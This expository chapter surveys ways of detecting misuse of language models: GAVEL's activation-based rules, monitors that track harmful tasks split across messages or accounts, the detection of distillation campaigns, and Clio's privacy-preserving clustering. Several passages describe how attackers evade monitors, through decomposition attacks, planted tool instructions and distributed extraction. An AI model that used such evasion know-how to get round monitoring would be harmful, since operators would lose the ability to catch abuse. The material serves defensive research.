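A probe for harmful requests has to learn a very broad category from its training examples, and it may learn their style instead. A defender can also train a detector on many narrower features, such as threats or talk of taxes, and write down which combinations count as misuse. Security analysts have long worked this way. Snort, a program from 1999 that inspects network traffic, and YARA, which searches files for signs of malware, apply rules that people write as text. A YARA rule might list three strings and match any file that contains the first and at least one of the other two. Analysts publish their rules, and others copy or adapt the ones they need.

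*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to language models. Its rules also combine features with AND, OR and NOT, but the features are in the model's activations instead of in bytes. Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the change in conference slides on the same system: rewording easily defeats rules about text, and labels such as "harmful" are too coarse because harm often comes from a combination of smaller things.

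### Cognitive elements

A *cognitive element* is a describable piece of model behaviour that a detector can look for in activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues define 23 of them. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click something or send money. Three are tasks, including creating content and building trust. Six are ways of behaving, such as threatening or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation or personal information. Several elements can be present at the same token.

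In practice, an element is whatever the model's activations have in common across a set of example sentences that somebody chose for it, although the name suggests a thought.

A rule built from elements that are too narrow needs dozens of them to cover every variant of a misuse, but elements that are too broad bring back the false positives. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from one concrete misuse, such as automating a particular phone scam, and defining only the few elements it involves.

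### From example sentences to an alarm

GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, wrote the example sentences, and the detector trained on 300 per element. For "threaten", a typical sentence warns someone that they will regret not paying. The monitored model, usually Mistral-7B, receives each sentence with the instruction to "think about" the element while revising it, and the researchers record its activations as it writes the revision. Detectors trained this way were more accurate than detectors trained on activations recorded while the model only read the sentences, or revised them under an instruction that didn't name the element.

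The researchers record only the activations output by the attention step, in which each layer brings in information from earlier tokens. For Mistral-7B, they join these outputs from layers 13 to 26 into one list $r_t$ of about 57,000 numbers for each token $t$. The rules caught 95.5% of misuse on average with attention outputs, compared with 82.3% with a different set of activations from the same layers.

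A small neural network $g$ then converts these lists, five tokens at a time, into 23 probabilities, one per element. Each training example is labelled with only one element, so a threat about unpaid tax would be labelled as a threat but not as taxation. These single labels apparently did little to teach the network that elements exclude each other, because 54% of the misuse conversations that GAVEL detected had tokens with several elements at once.

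The last step combines the tokens. Let $\theta_c$ be the threshold for element $c$, and let $W_t$ be a window of tokens that ends at $t$. The system records

$$s_t[c] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(r_u)[c] \ge \theta_c \text{ for some } u \in W_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and checks every rule against these values. If a rule matches, the system can stop the model, substitute a prepared reply or alter the activations to steer the model elsewhere. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether the rules detect misuse.

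In most of the experiments, the window was the whole conversation, so a single mistaken detection marks an element as present for the rest of the conversation. Suppose the network wrongly detects a given element in 1 of every 1,000 five-token segments. A conversation of 1,000 tokens has 200 segments, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18%. A rule that needs two such elements would then match about 3% of harmless conversations by mistake. Combining elements makes false matches considerably rarer, but they become more common as conversations get longer.

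### The phishing rule step by step

Phishing messages trick people into revealing information or opening a harmful link. GAVEL's rule for them is

$$\text{create content} \wedge (\text{click} \vee \text{provide} \vee \text{personal information}),$$

where "click" and "provide" are instructions to the reader. (The readable version in the paper has "grant" in place of "provide". These are separate elements in the list, so one of the two is presumably a slip.)

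The table shows how the rule might work while the model writes its answer to the earlier request, which asked for a page of a novel with a swindler's bank notice printed in full. The probabilities are invented, and the threshold is 0.5 for every element.

| Part of the answer | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Does the rule match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening scene of the novel | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
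| Heading of the notice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| Sentence that asks for the card number | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |

In the last row, "create content" has fallen below the threshold, but it still counts because it appeared earlier in the window. The rule requires only one of the three elements in brackets, and two are present. The rule matches before the notice is finished, so the system could still stop the answer.

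The alternatives in brackets let the rule catch some messages even when the detector misses an element. Suppose the detector recognises "create content" in 95% of scam messages, and "provide" and "personal information" in 80% each, independently. A rule requiring all three would catch 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 61%, of the messages, while a rule requiring the first and either of the others would catch 0.95 × (1 − 0.2²), or 91%.

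The rule works much like Polygraph's conjunction signatures, although GAVEL can only estimate whether each part is present. Polygraph learned its strings from copies of the worm, where the worm's author could plant decoys. In GAVEL, the defender chooses the elements and supplies all the training sentences, so an attacker has no comparable way to influence what the detector learns.

However, the rule depends on somebody's description of phishing, and it has no element for a false sender. A real bank's letter asking customers to click a link to the new terms also matches the rule, as does a CV, because it is structured content full of personal information. The rule would flag both even if the detector recognised every element perfectly.

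Operators who want an adjustable threshold can use a score for the whole rule. For a rule that requires $k$ elements with probabilities $P(c_1), \dots, P(c_k)$, the score is

$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(c_i)\right)^{1/k}.$$

Rozenfeld and colleagues chose this average because they expect it to fall sharply if any required element is missing. It falls less sharply for longer rules. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.30, adding a second 0.9 raises it to 0.43, and adding a third raises it to 0.52. Using the smallest probability instead would give 0.1 in all three cases.

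### Results on nine kinds of misuse

For each of nine kinds of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. The harmless conversations for racism, for example, include questions about the culture and history of ethnic groups. The researchers used 50 of each 150 misuse conversations to set thresholds and the other 100 for testing. Each conversation has between 7 and 18 exchanges.

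The table lists all nine rules. "Any instruction" means any of the seven instructions to the user. The last column gives false positive rates on related harmless conversations from three parts of the paper: the main comparison, a comparison with GPT-4, and the experiment on which activations to use.

| Misuse | Rule | Misuse caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) | 95% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
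| SQL injection (attacks on databases) | Write a database query AND incorrect query syntax | 89% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR pose as human OR sycophantic) | 90% | 0%, 1%, 0% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics | 99% | 2%, 1%, 1% |
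| Racism | Create content AND ethnicity AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 99% | 0%, 2%, 9% |
| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation | 86% | 2%, 0%, 0% |
| Romance scam | Engage emotionally AND (any instruction OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR pose as human) | 100% | 0%, 1%, 0% |
| Online shopping scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any instruction | 90% | 0%, 4%, 14% |

The three false positive rates for racism and for shopping scams differ too much for rounding to explain. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't explain the difference. Different thresholds or training runs could account for it, and either would make the zeros in the main comparison look less reliable.

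The GAVEL paper compares GAVEL with other detectors, including a classifier trained on the same model's activations but with one label for each kind of misuse instead of labels for separate elements. Balanced accuracy averages the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations let through. The last column comes from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations on many subjects.

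| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Misuse caught | Related harmless conversations flagged | UltraChat conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 94% | under 1% | 8.8% |
| Classifier with one label per misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 91% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 79% | 3% | 1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 0.69 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| JBShield | 0.41 | 0.63 | 28% | 1% | 1% |

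GAVEL's lead over Llama Guard 4 is larger than the published difference in balanced accuracy. Llama Guard's balanced accuracy is 0.88 when calculated from the table's other columns, but the published figure is 0.93. That figure is consistent with its ordinary accuracy, which is higher because five in six of the test conversations were harmless.

The general filters were at a disadvantage, though, because their own policies don't necessarily forbid writing about elections or flirting with a user. GAVEL had rules for the nine kinds of misuse in the test, and thresholds set on similar conversations. The classifier in the second row is a fairer comparison, because it had the same categories and the same source of activations. It flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged none in that comparison. This is the best evidence in the paper that splitting a misuse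 into elements helps to distinguish it from similar harmless conversations.

GPT-4.1 wrote the training sentences and both the misuse and the harmless conversations, so the detector could have learned features of GPT-4.1's style. GPT-5's check doesn't rule this out, because it would catch a wrongly labelled conversation but not a shared style. The tests also appear to replay finished conversations. If so, the activations come from Mistral-7B processing a scam that another model wrote, and they may differ from its activations when it writes one itself.

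A test in other languages is more reassuring. The example sentences were all in English, but across four of the nine categories GAVEL caught on average 94% of misuse in Spanish, 89% in Mandarin and 89% in English. It flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations in each language. A detector that relied on English vocabulary couldn't have done this, so the elements reflect something more abstract than words, which a defender needs to catch a scam request in Portuguese. The test doesn't show exactly what that is, because tone and the structure of a conversation can also survive translation.

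GAVEL is also cheap to run. Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds to produce a token, and GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds, or about 0.7%.

### False alarms in ordinary conversations

To get a more realistic false positive rate, Rozenfeld and colleagues ran GAVEL on 1,000 conversations from two outside collections. It flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat, the highest rate among the ten systems compared, and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum, which contains everyday conversations between people. UltraChat is closer to what a chatbot handles, although language models also wrote its conversations.

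The next table applies the earlier base-rate calculation to a million conversations, assuming that GAVEL catches 94% of misuse.

| Conversations with misuse | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.8% | 94 | 87,991 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 94 | 7,999 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.8% | 9,400 | 87,120 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 9,400 | 7,920 | 54% |

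In the first row, false alarms outnumber true ones by more than 900 to one. If every alarm stopped the conversation, about one in eleven harmless conversations would end because of a false alarm. By comparison, the final version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic.

It may seem odd that GAVEL did worse on ordinary conversations than on harmless ones chosen to resemble misuse. The number of rules could explain it. An ordinary conversation can set off any of the nine, whereas the curated tests probably checked each set of conversations only against its own rule. If each rule had a false positive rate of 1% and their mistakes were independent, then at least one of nine would match

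$$1 - 0.99^{9} \approx 8.6\%$$

of harmless conversations, which is very close to the measured 8.8%. A few broad rules could equally well have caused most of the alarms. Many UltraChat conversations ask the model to write something, and that already meets half of the phishing rule and half of the elections rule. The overall figure doesn't distinguish these explanations, but counting the alarms for each rule would.

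If false alarms add up this way, they would limit the size of a shared rule set. A hundred independent rules, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag 63% of harmless conversations. At 0.1% each, they would still flag almost 10%.

### Whether the rules describe the misuse

The elections rule matches any conversation in which the model creates content and electoral politics comes up. Taken literally, it covers both propaganda and a teacher's worksheet on how votes are counted. A company may want to forbid both, and Rozenfeld and colleagues intend GAVEL for company policies as well as for safety. But then the rule enforces a ban on political writing and doesn't distinguish propaganda from other political writing. The shopping rule has a similar problem, because a genuine shop's assistant also discusses personal details and payments and tells customers what to do next.

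The comparison with GPT-4 gives some evidence that the written rules are too broad. GPT-4 read the conversations as text, once with the definitions behind GAVEL's rules and once without them.

| Judge | Misuse caught, average | Harmless conversations flagged, average | Harmless election conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-4 with the definitions | 94% | 6% | 30% |
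| GPT-4 without the definitions | 92% | 0.1% | 0% |

When given the definitions, GPT-4 flagged almost a third of the harmless conversations about elections, presumably because those conversations fit the definitions. GAVEL flagged only 1% of the same kind of conversation, so its detector seems to recognise the elements more narrowly than their descriptions suggest. This narrowness helped in the test, but it makes the rules harder to audit, because a person who reads "create content AND electoral politics" can't tell which conversations the system will stop.

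Rozenfeld and colleagues point out that GAVEL's alarms are easier to explain than a single harmfulness score. When a rule matches, the operator can see which elements triggered it and at which tokens. If the shopping rule stops a genuine sale, for example, the operator can find the three elements responsible and decide whether to add a fourth. But an element's own boundaries are as hard to explain as those of any other probe.

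A further test shows why combining elements can still be useful. The misuse was covert advertising, in which a model appears to give neutral medical advice while steering the user towards a particular service. The rule required healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-play. GAVEL caught 182 of 250 such conversations, compared with 61 for GPT-4, and flagged 1 of 100 harmless ones. Individual sentences in such advice may look helpful, so it makes sense to look for several elements together. But promotion satisfies the second part of the rule even without deception, so the rule could also match an assistant that openly recommends its own clinic. With only 100 harmless conversations tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

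The rules can also be too narrow. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly avoid the elements, such as threats in a tax scam, without spoiling the attack. But threats aren't necessary to tax scams in general, since many promise a refund instead of threatening a fine. GAVEL's detection rates mostly held up when the researchers disguised conversations in ways that often misled GPT-4. The researchers left attacks aimed at the elements themselves to future work, so their claim rests so far only on an argument about how scams work.

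GAVEL's rules can also contain NOT, which Polygraph's lists of required strings could not express, although none of the nine rules uses it. An operator could use NOT to exempt, for example, conversations that teach people to recognise scams. This would be risky because a malicious user could easily add the feature that triggers the exemption.

### Sharing the rules

The example sentences and the rules are ordinary text, so organisations can exchange them. Pankajakshan and colleagues imagine public collections, built from community contributions and government standards, from which each organisation copies and edits what it needs. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* compares this plan to the Snort and YARA rule sets. GAVEL is still a research project, according to the brief, which relays a Dark Reading report on the team's presentation at the Black Hat USA 2026 security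 conference.

The comparison with YARA is limited because activations differ from one model to another, whereas a YARA rule gives the same result for the same file on any computer. Each organisation has to pass the shared sentences through its own model and train its own detector, so two companies could adopt the same rule and get different verdicts on the same conversation. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that the same sentences and rules worked on four models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters, though the smaller or weaker ones sometimes gave noisier signals.

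*Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules* (Nabeel, 2026) presents SCIARA, a tool from the security company Palo Alto Networks that applies YARA's rule format to the meaning of text rather than to activations. *AASE* (2026) applies probes to activations for purposes that include enforcing company policies.

Writing sentences and rules for every new misuse would take a lot of work, so Rozenfeld and colleagues built a tool in which language models do most of this work from a description of the misuse. In tests on conversations from outside collections, the tool's output caught 97% of examples of political risk, 91% of racist texts and 98% of homophobic ones, but only 76% of requests for help with phishing. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't report how many harmless texts the automatically written rules flagged, so the detection rates are only weak evidence that the rules separate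 harmful texts from harmless ones.

The false positive rate is also the figure that transfers least well between organisations. Someone who writes a YARA rule can run it on a large collection of clean files before publishing it, and the result will hold for anyone with similar files. A published GAVEL rule has no such assurance, so an organisation that adopts one would have to measure the rule's false positive rate again on its own model and its own users' conversations.

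## Patterns that show only across many messages or accounts

A detector that reads one request at a time can't recognise a harmful task that somebody has split into harmless-looking requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, so no single request revealed the fraud.

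If a harmful task needs several parts, the necessary feature is that one person obtains all of them, which no single request can show. A detector that flags any one part will also flag everyone who wants that part for an honest reason. The detector therefore has to read the whole conversation (as Anthropic's exchange classifier and GAVEL's longest windows already do), everything one user has asked, or the combined traffic of many accounts.

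Requiring all the parts to be present can greatly reduce false alarms, as it did for Polygraph's conjunctions. If 1% of honest users want each of four parts, and these needs are independent, only one honest user in 100 million wants all four. But needs are rarely independent; for example, someone opening a small web shop may want a login page, a payment form and a customer email in the same week.

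### Adding up evidence within a conversation

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks that take several messages, describes monitors that update a risk estimate with every message and ask for a review once the estimate passes a threshold. The simplest way to do this is Bayes' rule, in which each message multiplies the odds that the conversation is harmful by

$$\frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{harmful conversation})}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{harmless conversation})}.$$

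Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and each message in a particular conversation is four times as likely to appear in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. The probability that this conversation is harmful is 0.04% after the first message, 9% after five and 87% after eight. This calculation assumes that each message is new evidence, which is often wrong. If a nurse asks eight questions about overdoses because of her job, the calculation counts that one reason eight times.

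*DeepContext* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a learned memory instead of a fixed formula. The monitor keeps a numerical summary of the conversation, updates it with each new message, and uses it to estimate the risk.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how well monitors recognise harmful tasks split across several requests. The requests came from DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 alongside their own sequential monitor. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi used part of it, with 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless sequences. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, acted as the agent carrying out the requests and also simulated the agent's tools.

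In the basic sequential design, a language model rereads the conversation after every message, writes a few sentences of reasoning and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The monitor averages five such scores and flags the conversation when the average reaches a threshold.

Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first flag came at a useful time. In one of their conversations, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be premature, and one at message 71 would be too late to prevent anything. They therefore defined a harm window, which runs from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until the action that completes the goal.

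The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%. The last column comes from a second test on instructions an attacker planted in text returned by a tool.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks flagged | First flag inside the harm window | AUROC on planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
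| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Passages that another model has picked out from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |
| User and tool messages so far, with a prompt from Chen and colleagues | 94.9% | 26.1% | 0.585 |

Reading the whole conversation raised the share of split tasks flagged from 78% to about 95%. The monitor that read one message at a time still did fairly well, probably because that message came from the agent. The agent has read the earlier messages, so its current action can reveal a purpose that the user's latest request doesn't.

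The second monitor caught the most split tasks but performed close to chance on planted instructions. In that test, the harmless conversations also contain planted instructions, but the agent ignores them. A monitor can tell the harmful and harmless conversations apart by judging the agent's action, but if it reacts to alarming content, it gives both a high score.

Even the best monitor raised its first flag inside the harm window in only half of the split tasks. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. Early warnings may still be useful if they lead to closer attention rather than a block. *TRACE* (2026) has a scale for judging conversations that would suit this. One level covers conversations that are clearly heading towards harm but whose current message is still safe to answer. The next covers disguised requests that the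 model could not answer without producing something harmful.

The monitors also had trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's action still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies on most models. A company might well want to know about those users, but stopping the conversation would prevent no harm because the agent has already refused.

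A false positive rate of 10% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, where harmful conversations are rare. The timing figures are also uncertain, because a language model marked the start of each harm window. When a different model labelled 40 of the conversations, the two models chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them.

Rereading earlier messages takes the most computation. In a conversation of 70 messages, a monitor that starts from the beginning after each new message reads 2,485 messages in total, while one that reads each message once reads 70. Storing intermediate calculations or keeping a running memory, as DeepContext does, can avoid much of this work.

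### Keeping a record for each user

A user can start a new conversation for each part of a task, so Brown and colleagues made the decision per user instead of per conversation. Their dataset contains parts of two kinds of questions in biology and computer security: dangerous ones that leading models refuse, and others that the models answer. Llama Guard 3 barely distinguished parts of the dangerous questions from parts of the others, with an AUROC of 0.60. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised this to 0.76. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because every part of a dangerous question counts as harmful, even if it is an ordinary textbook question.

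Their user-level monitor works in three steps.

1. A classifier scores each of the user's prompts for harm.
2. The system keeps the 30 highest-scoring prompts from the user's history, however old they are.
3. A language model reads these together, from the most to the least suspicious, and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

With Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) as the final judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the method needs a judge that is good at recognising how prompts fit together. It adds only one model call per request and a short list of prompts per user. But the users were simulated, with histories drawn at random from the dataset. Real honest users also have projects, so a biology student's 30 most alarming prompts might look much like a harmful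 plan.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, record what a user has obtained instead of what the user seems to intend. Experts first list the components that a harmful project requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks which components they contain. If $v_j$ is the list of marks for session $j$, the user's record is

$$V = v_1 \vee v_2 \vee \dots \vee v_m,$$

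where $\vee$ means that a component counts as present if any session contains it. For a project with four components, sessions marked (1,0,0,0), (0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,0) give the record (1,0,1,0), or two of four. Repeated and harmless sessions add nothing. The system flags the user when the record contains a chosen share of the components.

Isak and Dressman compared this with two other detectors on 336 cases. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, assuming half of the cases were attacks.

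| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | Other cases flagged, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 75 | 3 |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 121 | 7 |
| Records components across sessions (Magnet) | 126 | 6 |

Looking across sessions clearly helped. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the second detector, a difference that could be due to chance. Its six false alarms give a false positive rate of about 3.6%, again too high for a service where few users are attackers. The tests also covered only two kinds of harm, and Magnet can recognise only projects that an expert has already broken down.

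Magnet's record never shrinks, so the longer honest people use a service, the more likely they are to have collected every component by chance. Suppose an honest user has a 1% chance each month of obtaining each of four components, independently. The chance of having all four is about 0.02% after one year but 4.2% after five. An operator could let old marks expire, but would then miss attackers who take longer than the expiry period to collect all four.

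A simpler sign is a user who keeps rephrasing a request the model has refused. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends searching for rejected prompts with nearly the same meaning. People also rephrase harmless questions that the model has refused, so this sign is useful only if the model refuses few harmless requests.

All these methods depend on knowing which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that without a reliable way to group requests, these methods no longer offer a useful defence.

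### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

Some abuse involves so many accounts that investigators have to work out from the traffic which ones belong together. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude.

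Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is about 670 per account, which a programmer who uses the model heavily might also reach, so volume per account would have been a weak signal.

The prompts looked ordinary too. Anthropic's example, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning", could have come from any company that sells data analysis. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

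Anthropic used other signals to connect the accounts and identify who ran them. The traffic it attributes to DeepSeek was synchronised and came from accounts that shared payment methods. Anthropic also compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and matched the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's public product plans. Unnamed industry partners had seen some of the same activity.

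Some of these signals are harder for an attacker to change than others. Training a model on Claude's answers takes a large number of answers about the skills it is meant to learn, so the attacker can hardly avoid sending many requests concentrated on a few skills. Sharing payment cards and running accounts on matching schedules are only convenient, so the attacker can change them more easily.

Anthropic says it has built classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools for finding coordinated accounts, but doesn't explain how any of them work. It gives no thresholds or error rates, and doesn't say how many suspected groups turned out to be innocent. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could keep their traffic below a published threshold, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from checking the figures.

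This account comes from a company accusing its competitors, and in the same post Anthropic argues for the export controls on computer chips that it has long supported. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI and Google report similar attempts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek the year before, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). These companies' reports make it more plausible that such campaigns happen, but they also come from competitors and don't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

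In October 2026, Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the claim without outside confirmation and does not specify whether the false positive rate is per request or per account. If it is per account, a service with a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them.

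### Finding a group by meaning

Most deployed defences against model extraction analyse one account at a time, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) instead compares all the traffic in a period with traffic from earlier periods known to be harmless, which can reveal a change without linking any accounts. A defender can then group requests by meaning to find out which accounts caused the change.

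To group requests by meaning, a system first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering method then groups similar embeddings. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every request to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its requests, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Two requests for the same analysis can end up in the same group even if they share few words.

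A cluster shows only that many people asked for similar things, so the last step is to test whether anything else about it is unusual. In an invented example, 2% of accounts on a service normally share a payment card with another account in their cluster.

| Cluster | Accounts | Requests today | Requests on a usual day | Share of requests in the busiest hour | Accounts that share a card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
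| Instructions for data analysis | 200 | 24,000 | 1,200 | 5% | 150 |
| Questions about one poem | 200 | 800 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Dinner recipes | 5,000 | 9,000 | 8,800 | 15% | 100 |

The recipes are normal in every column. The poem has 80 times its usual number of requests, most of them within an hour, because a class has an essay due. A test based on volume or sudden bursts would rank the class as more suspicious than the data-analysis cluster, which has only 20 times its usual number.

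Two other details make the data-analysis cluster look suspicious. Its accounts sent 120 requests each, spread almost evenly over day and night, which suggests that a program sent them. Also, 150 of its 200 accounts share a payment card, when about 4 would be normal. If accounts shared cards independently, chance would rarely produce more than 10. But an employer who pays for 150 staff accounts with one card would produce the same number, so someone still has to check before banning anybody.

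Researchers who study fraud and automated accounts have developed more general tests for groups that act in lockstep. One approach uses a table with a row for each account and a column for each action, and looks for a dense block, which is a group of accounts that have nearly all taken the same actions. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* lists harmless coordination as a known source of error in such tests.

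### Clio and the privacy of clusters

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for learning how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, and the system clusters the summaries with embeddings and k-means. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster, and analysts see only these.

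Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of the summaries and again out of the cluster descriptions. The system then deletes clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. On 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true topic categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

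Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing search-engine spam with the free version of Claude, and banned them. The abuse was not visible in any single conversation, because a request for a web page full of keywords is ordinary. However, the results in the 2024 paper exclude business customers and programmers' direct access to the model, and much of the distillation traffic came through those channels.

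The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it also limits what Clio can detect. If one person splits a dangerous task over ten conversations, those conversations will never form a cluster that meets the minimum. Lowering the minimum would reveal more small groups, but also more about innocent people with rare concerns.

Tamkin and colleagues say that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to written summaries, so they rely on tests. Those tests cover only the leaks that the testers thought to look for. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

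### Stored messages and linked accounts

Monitors that follow individual users need more intrusive records than Clio's analysts see. Brown and colleagues' system keeps each user's most suspicious prompts, which are likely to include questions about illness, drugs or crime that the user would least want others to read. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), which studies hateful stories told through series of harmless-looking pictures, recommends that providers keep users' inputs in order and judge their combined meaning before making each new image. Magnet could store less, because it needs only the marks after each session. But a list of the weapon components that a user has supposedly obtained is also sensitive, especially if it is wrong and the user can't see it.

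Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints and network addresses to link accounts run by the same person. Each of these can also link accounts that belong to different people, such as family members who share a credit card or students on a university network. They can also connect accounts that one person keeps separate for good reasons, such as a journalist's accounts for work and for private questions.

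When a group detector makes a mistake, it affects everyone in the group. Suppose a service tests 5,000 clusters a day, and each harmless cluster has a 0.1% chance of looking coordinated. About five harmless clusters would be flagged each day. If each has 200 accounts, automatic bans would shut out 1,000 innocent people daily, perhaps including a class the night before a deadline. A reviewer could prevent this by checking only those five clusters, but might have to read some of the students' messages to recognise a class.
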